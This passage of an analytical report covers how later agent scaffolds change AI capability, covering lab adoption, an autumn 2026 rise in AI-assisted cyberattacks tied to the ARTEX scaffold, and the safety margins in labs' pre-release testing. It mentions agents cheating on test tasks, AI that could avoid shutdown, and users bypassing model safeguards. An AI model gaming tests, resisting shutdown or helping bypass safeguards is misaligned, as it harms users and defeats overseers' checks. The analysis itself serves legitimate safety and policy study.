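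The sharp change is in how human effort grows with the length of a job, which needn't cause a jump in practice. If agents improve so that human effort per decision halves every six months, the amount of work one person can direct doubles every six months, and the trend stays smooth however close the effort gets to zero. Liang also admits that the prediction of no middle stage is the one most likely to be wrong. For example, an agent that learned from early decisions what the person wanted would need less and less help as a long job went on.

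### Adoption inside AI companies

AI companies will probably put agents to use faster than anyone else, because their staff understand the tools, can try new models before release, and already do most of their work on computers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share completed without help rose between March and October as follows:

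| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled at both task lengths, and within each month they were 37% to 50% lower for tasks twice as long. This implies that the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months. As a rough comparison, METR's time horizons grew at a similar pace in early 2026. OpenAI's researchers seem to have made use of better models about as fast as the models improved, which suggests that little unused ability was building up. Data from only two months can't show whether the rise between them was steady.

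The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks for agents, which would be a gain from working practice. The choice of task matters a great deal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

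The average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than almost any other employer would spend on software for one person, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. A firm that copied OpenAI's scaffolds and working methods exactly might therefore be unable to afford the same results. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop".

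Anthropic has changed how it works even faster, at least by its own measure. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by the time people would need for each task. By August, it led 26%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This is a very large change in six months, though the exact figures deserve caution because some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

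It also probably contributed to the doubled pace of improvement that METR found in Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current speed-up. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

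Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. A model's overall ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If the two had contributed equally to progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

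Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power matters as much as their labour, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to √(labour × computing power). To triple that rate without more computing power, researchers must work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

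By the same calculation, if a late scaffold made every researcher ten times as fast overnight, algorithms would at first improve about three times as fast and models about twice as fast. A month later, the models would be one month ahead of their old trend. A sudden jump in researchers' speed would therefore lead to a faster trend in model capability. Cotra warns that this trend could keep accelerating, since better models would speed up the researchers further.

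How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that AI's own share of the speed-up falls below half once this is counted. If Tadepalli is right, part of Anthropic's gain depended on a second complement, computing power, which takes a lot of money and some time to build.

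According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. An executive's judgement is weaker evidence than METR's assessment, which drew on internal performance data. A lab could have excellent models and plenty of AI-written code without getting much faster, for instance if its researchers still had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

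### Where a jump could survive the delay

People who work alone don't have to wait for an organisation to change. A freelance programmer can rearrange their whole business around agents in a week. A new company has no old procedures to replace, and McElheran and colleagues found that young firms with plans to grow lost less from adopting AI than older ones did. In software or design, such a firm could take customers from slower rivals within a year or two.

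In larger organisations, a jump is most likely where a single rule limits work that agents can already do. Suppose a company requires a person to spend five minutes checking each hour of an agent's work. One person can then supervise at most 12 agents. If the company decides that automatic tests are good enough, that limit disappears the same day, and the number of agents depends only on the company's budget. A regulator could remove a similar limit for a whole industry. The quality of the extra work would depend on how many errors the checks had been catching.

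Progress inside AI companies can also look like a jump from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Including the company's internal models shows a general acceleration. Anthropic's staff could adapt to each internal model as it arrived, while everyone else received several months of improvement in one release.

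Slow adoption may also make later jumps faster, because a firm that has moved its work to agents can often switch to a better model or scaffold without reorganising again. The factory data give this slight support, since plants that already relied on statistical forecasts were more likely to use AI. Suppose firms take between one and five years to reorganise around agents. The average gain across firms then rises smoothly over those years. But if a new scaffold in year six doubles the length of the tasks agents can complete, and works with firms' existing practices, most firms could benefit within weeks.

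## Whether the risk of misuse jumps as well

Ordinary firms take time to use agents well, partly because they have to approve purchases and retrain staff. These delays mostly don't apply to criminals who break into computers or to other misuse, so a late scaffold could raise the harm people do with AI long before it raises productivity. Cyberattacks are the best test of this so far, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and governments keep some record of the damage. Misuse that requires a laboratory or scarce materials would probably rise more slowly.

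### Why attackers can adopt agents faster

Hacking also suits agents unusually well. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Automated tools do well when success is clear, and an attack either works or it doesn't. Defence has no equally clear sign of success, and defenders work on live systems, where a faulty fix can stop a company's business just as an attack can. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, while attackers usually lose almost nothing when an attack fails.

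Attackers can therefore use agents that a firm would reject. Hardly any company would trust its accounts to an agent that finishes only 12% of its jobs, but an attacker who runs one against 100 similar organisations gets into 12 of them on average. (Real failures aren't independent, and a well-protected organisation may resist every attempt.)

Taken alone, attackers' tolerance for failure makes a jump in misuse risk less likely. If unreliable tools are already worth using, attackers will start using them early, and the harm will grow with each small improvement.

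A fall in price is a likelier source of sudden change. An attack is worth attempting when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of earning the attacker $500, which makes it worth $10 on average. It would not be worth $300 of a skilled person's time. An agent that costs $5 to run would make it profitable to attack that firm and every similar one on the same day, even if the attacks were no cleverer than before.

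Attackers can also copy each other's tools. If one person publishes a good scaffold for hacking, all the other attackers can use it within hours, without having to reorganize a business first.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers had combined scaffolds designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

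Officials had only recently recognised the rise. In a September article, Martin noted record numbers of software fixes but no comparable increase in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still described the increase as one that experts expected but had not yet observed.

Japan has the clearest numbers. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, companies reported fewer than 200 breaches a month to the country's privacy regulator from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September figure at 303.

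That is about 10 reports a day in September and 52 a day in early October, a rise of 2.4 doublings. Reports had grown by at least 0.6 doublings in the three months from June to September. At that pace the October rise would have taken up to a year, so the reports clearly jumped.

The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reported breaches. One intrusion at a company that stores data for others can lead each of its customers to file a report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a single attack on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies. Japanese firms also have to report a breach within days of discovering it, so the counts depend on when breaches are discovered, and alarming news may have led more firms to look for them.

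But double counting can't explain the whole rise. The same article cites a private survey in which breaches at such service providers stayed below 10 a month until the summer and reached 52 in November. So even the number of breached providers seems to have risen at least fivefold.

The United States has warnings but no comparable count. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, reported AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and other critical organisations around the world. (Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points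 out that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

### Late tools or new models

Much of the alarm concerns ARTEX, an open-source scaffold that its developer said was for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, or an open one such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. If ARTEX caused the rise in misuse, attackers should mostly have used models that were already available, but if new models caused it, attackers should have switched to them just before the rise began.

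| 2026 | Models | Tools and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | |
| July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | A developer publishes ARTEX |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but delays its weights by two weeks | First known abuse of ARTEX |
| September | | The rise that the NCSC observed begins |
| October | | The developer withdraws ARTEX, and breach reports surge in Japan |

The dates alone can't settle the question, because strong open models and the new scaffold arrived in the same three months. Aspen Digital notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, judged GLM-5.2 to be only four to seven months behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 came even closer to American models at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3's weights were due to be released at the end of August, just before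 the rise began.

The evidence on which models attackers ran points more towards tools than towards new models. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominated on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who tracks dozens of hacking groups, said in Johnson's article that "these are older models". In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes. However, the FBI names only the Flash family and not the version, so some attackers may have had a recent one.

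A test by the US defence contractor Booz Allen shows how much a hacking scaffold can add to an existing model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on Booz Allen's index, ranking 15th of 18 models and 67 points behind Anthropic's Mythos. With a scaffold made for attacks, it rivalled Mythos. As with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the gain was this large partly because the first set-up got so little out of the model. But an attacker with poor tools starts from the same position, and gets the whole gain by downloading better ones.

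In May, two months before ARTEX's release, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compared several similar scaffolds and found that none was best at every task. Attackers don't need a specialised scaffold. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced one campaign to a person who ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, the general-purpose scaffold that did well in Zheng and colleagues' programming tests. The confirmed damage in that campaign, however, came from the attacker's manual work.

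So the function had existed for some time, and ARTEX seems to have made it more convenient to use. The FBI says that it lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once, and that some intruders have gained high-level access in under three hours. This may be a modest improvement for a skilled hacker, but someone who previously couldn't carry out any attack gains the whole capability at once.

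There is also evidence against attributing too much to scaffolds. PentesterLab (2026) describes a security team, Winfunc, that used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in the widely used web server NGINX. The team's earlier software had to guide the models through each stage of the search. Newer models do much more of the reasoning themselves, and the team is now removing parts of its scaffold.

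Late tooling therefore probably explains more of the autumn's rise than any single new model, but the tools depended on cheap models that had only recently become good enough. The NCSC attributes the rise to the combination of the two. Nobody has published an experiment that would separate their effects by running the open models of 2025 in ARTEX and those of autumn 2026 in an older scaffold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

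An earlier jump was credited to a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In AISI's tests, as summarised by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, with nobody there to respond.

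Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test *exploitation* (turning a known flaw into a working attack). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

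IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead is nearly two extra doublings, which is a large jump.

It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder. Some earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

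Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes someone with early access as saying that AI had been finding more bugs than researchers could handle "for months if not years". Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it is better at judging how serious a flaw is and raises fewer false alarms, which would save a lot of human checking. If so, part of its benefit came from removing a bottleneck that had held back older models.

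The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. Capability can also jump without a matching jump in impact. Exploitation ability rose sharply in April 2026, but more than five months later Martin still reported no comparable rise in attacks. Anthropic controlled who could use the model, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that even those with access needed considerable expertise to get good results from it.

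The attacks then increased in the autumn, with models that were mostly weaker than Mythos Preview. Misuse evidently depended more on having access to a model and an easy way to use it than on how capable the best existing model was.

The next jump could reach attackers differently, because they will already have the scaffolds and some practice in using them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, reported a second rise in the leading models' hacking ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved AISI's hardest test network, in which the testers had planted no flaw. If open models remain four to seven months behind, attackers will have a similar model between April and July 2027, and the number of attacks could rise within days.

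### Released weights and leaked scaffolds

A company that runs a model on its own computers can act against misuse after it begins. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI can detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, while open models offer fewer ways to intervene. Governments can also restrict hosted models. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards.

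Nobody can withdraw a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, once people have downloaded them. Every better scaffold that appears later makes those copies more useful, up to the limit of the model's latent capability, which further training can raise. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, before ARTEX was public. Anyone who had saved the model could connect it to ARTEX weeks later, and Z.ai could not stop them. For the same reason, the two weeks Z.ai spent strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards could protect only against tools and methods its testers knew of or could imagine.

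A published scaffold is just as hard to recall. The developer of ARTEX removed it on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition continued to spread. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of them belong to researchers and legitimate security testers. Still, the withdrawal didn't stop the spread, and the publicity may have helped it.

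Secret scaffolds can also leak, and companies guard them less carefully than weights. Gundlach and colleagues mention that the scaffolding behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. They think a leak is less dangerous when the scaffold is closely fitted to the company's own model, because a thief would also need the weights to get the full benefit. A leaked scaffold that works with any model could improve many open models at once. They suggest companies could limit the damage by making a scaffold depend on tools that only the company or other legitimate organisations can access.

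For coding products, the danger from leaked scaffold code is probably small at present. Claude Code did about as well as simple open scaffolds in most of Liu and Han's comparisons, so a thief would have gained little from its code. A leak would matter far more if a company had privately built a function that every public scaffold lacked. Outsiders with open models would then gain several months of that company's work in one day, and nobody would have seen gradual improvement beforehand as a warning.

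### Old weaknesses and better defences

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the autumn's attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, persistence and cost. The agents were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier scaffold. The agency concluded that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

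This is good evidence against a leap in what attackers can do, but weaker evidence against a leap in harm. Organisations had tolerated these weaknesses for years because few people had the time to look for them. The neglected flaws were a kind of overhang on the victims' side, and cheap agents let attackers exploit many of them in a few months. If so, the rise in harm may be partly temporary. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

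Defenders can use the same models and scaffolds. CyberScoop describes companies that build their own scaffolds to turn general models into security tools. Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies in Epoch AI's review, claims that leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Open models help defenders too. Fortune reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used a Chinese one during an AI-driven attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence.

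But a fix protects an organisation only once it is installed, so defenders still face the slow part of adoption. Johnson notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages in the United States that autumn, which is the kind of damage Chismon said defenders have to fear. The FBI now wants companies to let software take the first steps against an intruder without waiting for approval. Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the software would cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected systems at once, and staff would review the decision afterwards. A company that agreed could respond in seconds rather than hours, but it would sometimes shut down a healthy system by mistake.

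## What later scaffolding does to safety tests made before release

Before the leading AI companies release a model, they test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. If it could, they add safeguards or restrict who may use it. But people may use the model for years, with scaffolds that nobody had built when it was tested. Testers therefore have to judge both what the model can do today and how much more it could do with scaffolds built later.

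### An eight-hour model and a twenty-hour threshold

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches 20 hours, and its new model scores 8 hours in the best scaffold available. Over the next two years, better scaffolds double the model's horizon, and larger computing budgets add another 30%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

8 × 2 × 1.3 = 20.8 hours

The model has crossed the threshold although its weights haven't changed. The company could have allowed for this with a *safety margin*, acting at a score below the threshold. The highest safe score is the threshold divided by the expected later gain. Here that is 20 ÷ 2.6, or about 7.7 hours, so the 8-hour score should already have triggered the safeguards.

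The answer depends on the assumptions. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people combine several enhancements for the same task, though they had too little data to check. If a good scaffold already provides most of the benefit of a larger budget, the larger budget might add only 5%, and the model would reach only 16.8 hours.

Measurement error can matter as much as later scaffolds. The top of METR's plausible range for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more than twice its best estimate. If the 8-hour model's estimate were too low by that much, the model would already be at 17 hours at release, and a further gain of less than a fifth would take it over the threshold.

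Retesting a model after release can reduce the margin a company needs. If the gains arrive evenly over the two years, the horizon grows by about 27% every six months. A company that retests every six months then needs to allow for only that much growth instead of 160%, provided it can still restrict the model after a bad result. But if one late scaffold produces the whole gain, the horizon can jump from 8 hours to 20.8 hours between two tests, so the company needs the full margin however often it tests.

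### Getting the most out of a model before release

Testers can reduce the gap by using several scaffolds, large computing budgets and repeated attempts before release. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to test with the "best presently-available scaffolds", the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could. The aim is to draw out about as much capability as a determined attacker would.

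In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated the models.

One common check is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, although METR allowed it 32 million. But a plateau may only mean that one scaffold has reached its limit. GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard scaffold rose by only about 3 points between the two highest levels of reasoning effort, but the model scored far higher in the scaffold that kept its reasoning. Trying several very different scaffolds is a better check, but it can't show the value of a function they all lack. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a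 lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### METR's six-month forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Testers can also forecast what will happen after the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR considered the dangers of AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and of AI that can obtain the money and computers it needs and avoid being shut down. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months if the trend continued.

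1. METR drew many random samples from its results. Each sample gave one estimate of the model's horizon and one of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving.
2. In each sample, it extended the trend from a point 60 days before the release, since OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. For example, if research sped up tenfold, people would have almost no time to check the AI's code, because in some areas a detailed check takes more than a tenth as long as writing the code.

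The forecast covers later scaffolds only indirectly, through METR's trend, which already includes the usual gains from them. To look for an unusual gain, METR ran the model in OpenAI's Codex and in a simple scaffold that compacts its history. The model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's own scaffold, and its horizon in Codex was under an hour. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks, for technical reasons. Changes to the grading made more difference, raising the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR removed seven faulty tasks and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success.

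METR names several limits. A breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that the company had shared any elicitation technique known to improve results drastically. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published evaluation, which did not cover misuse such as help with biological weapons.

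METR was confident partly because it had seen agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. Scaffolding that arrives later could remove this reassurance. Anthropic blamed many of its shopkeeping agent's mistakes on missing scaffolding, so an agent that fails at such work today might do much better with the right scaffolding.

The forecast also applied only to OpenAI. By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, already close to the worst case forecast for OpenAI's models in April. OpenAI's newest model was well below that limit, but anyone who applied the limit to the whole industry would have had little margin left.

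A 20-hour threshold would have been hard to enforce in any case. METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any real agent on every task. It would have scored only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. A company with a 20-hour threshold would have had to act well below it, because the test could not show when a model had reached 20 hours.

### What the companies promise

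OpenAI's framework has counterparts in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies say they leave room for error, but none gives a number.

| Company and date of text | Margin | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No stated size | The calendar: a risk report on all public models every 3 to 6 months |
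| OpenAI, April 2025 | No stated size, but allows for test results being too low | A more capable model or agent, or a significant change in how the company offers an existing one |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Alert thresholds" that give warning before a danger level | A later version of a model with meaningful new capabilities |

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the number because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to say how large the buffer should be. In one area, its tests had never been set up to establish the buffer. The same revision allowed later enhancements to accumulate for six months instead of three before a full reassessment, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

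Google DeepMind links its margin to its testing schedule. Its alert thresholds should give warning if a model might reach a danger level before the next full assessment, as in the 27% example. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. Its tests include "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", but it acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than it puts into testing for one. For AI research, though, it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than its own staff, and it may judge the danger partly by how much its models speed up its own work.

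OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's main triggers depend on the company's own actions. But the developer of ARTEX made existing models easier to use for hacking without any AI company changing a model or the terms of its release. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, and Google DeepMind monitors its models after release, but neither company sets a deadline for responding to an outsider's scaffold. Anthropic's schedule is better here because it requires a new report within about six months, though the policy doesn't oblige the company to repeat its old tests in the new scaffold.

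OpenAI may soon change the text of its Preparedness Framework, which it still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had put the model at that level. It wrote that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI was sensible to judge the model and its tools together, because an attacker will use both.

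A margin also matters less if little happens when a model crosses it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next danger level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

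METR (2025) has written a template to help developers draw up a safety framework in line with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. The template includes state-of-the-art elicitation, "appropriate safety margins", and fixed points during development and deployment for lighter and fuller tests. An earlier version also has a section on reassessing a model after material changes. Developers have to choose the size of the margin themselves, so those in Europe face the same difficulty that led Anthropic to drop its number.

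### How wide a margin should be

For programming tasks, the measured gains suggest that allowing for a factor of two would usually cover later scaffolds, if the original test used a good scaffold. METR doubted that the gain would be larger even for a model specially trained for Codex. Measurement error requires a separate allowance.

A test run with a poor scaffold needs a much wider margin. Opus 4.5's odds of success on CORE-Bench rose almost fivefold when it moved to Claude Code. On METR's tasks, a fourfold difference in odds separates 50% success from 80%, and the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about four to five and a half times shorter than those they complete 50% of the time. If the same relationship held on CORE-Bench, the better scaffold would have increased the time horizon five- to sevenfold, enough to take an 8-hour model to at least 40 hours. A few weeks of elicitation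 work before release could therefore be more useful than adding a large margin to a careless test.

Average gains are a poor guide to gains on rare and dangerous tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text helped one model as much as 5 times the training compute on two easier tests and 67 times on university course problems. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. On a hard mathematics test, their formula gave 1,700 times, which they suspect is too high.

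Suppose a new scaffold lengthens a model's time horizon tenfold, from 8 hours to 80, on one of ten dangerous tasks and does nothing for the other nine. A margin of 2.5 would easily cover the average gain, which is only 26% when averaged in doublings, but not the gain on that one task. Someone who wants to cause harm can choose that task and the scaffold that suits it. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 system by Boiko and others that connected a model to laboratory robots so that it could synthesise chemicals. Such an addition would hardly change the model's score on a general programming test. Testers should therefore set a separate margin for each danger, using scaffolds made for that kind of work and the largest plausible gain.

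A lower pass mark is another way to build in a margin. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's rule from 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. On METR's curve, a model that completes 8-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of 72 hours or more about 10% of the time. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10% is therefore equivalent to a margin of at least nine times in task length, although the curve is unreliable that far out.

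Wide margins have drawbacks. If horizons double every 129 days, as METR estimates, a margin of 2.5 brings in safeguards about six months before models reach the threshold, and a margin of ten about 14 months before. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as the defenders at Hugging Face who turned to a Chinese model during an attack. And a company that holds a model back for a year may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, in which case the delay protects few people.

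If the margin is so wide that every new model sets off the alarm, staff will learn to ignore it. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold when a model has reached it but is still far from the danger level. This avoids needless alarms but also lets a company under commercial pressure shrink its margin one model at a time.

Companies can reduce these costs by adding safeguards in stages. Logging suspicious use is cheap, so a company could start logging at a fivefold margin and restrict access only at a twofold margin. Google DeepMind's "tracked capability levels" are a step in this direction. They cover significant risks below its critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards.

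### Improvements by outsiders, and limits on training compute

A developer can control its own tests but not what everyone else builds. Davidson and colleagues argue for wider regulation because adding abilities to a model costs far less than training it. They estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could pay. Further training to add an ability usually costs 1% or less of the original training, which for GPT-4 would be $500,000 or less. The cheapest cases in their survey cost under 0.01%, which would be less than $5,000. So only a few companies can create a leading model, but thousands of people can make it more capable, including in ways its developer did not foresee.

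Davidson and colleagues think a developer could manage with a smaller margin and less exhaustive testing if it runs the model on its own computers and monitors its use well. If anyone can download the model's weights, the margin has to cover everything people will later build for it.

Improvements that need little compute also weaken rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ falls just under the limit. Further training that uses 1% as much compute brings the total to 8.08 × 10²⁴, and a scaffold adds nothing. But if the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs on the relevant tasks like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵, four times the limit. A government that tracked AI chips to find large training runs would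 also miss these improvements.

A compute limit can still help regulators decide which models to test first. Larger models often gain more from enhancements, according to Davidson and colleagues, so the models with the most training compute probably have the most untapped ability. But a model below the limit may not stay harmless. Davidson and colleagues want governments to extend their rules to later enhancements and to the way companies deploy models. For example, a public testing institute could keep copies of important open models, run each major new scaffold on them, and warn defenders within days of a jump in capability.

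## Whether early work on agents makes later progress smoother

Safety margins and repeated tests are ways to cope with late scaffolds. Another option is to build good scaffolds early, so that later ones have less unused ability to release. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluations team, which later became METR, had asked him to explain publicly why he wanted the team to publish more about the agents it tested.

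Investors were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot to overall performance, a small extra investment could make AI much more capable. He called this neglected work "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, investors would spend much more on them and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of those improvements in 2023 would leave fewer for the later rush.

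### A day now for half a day later

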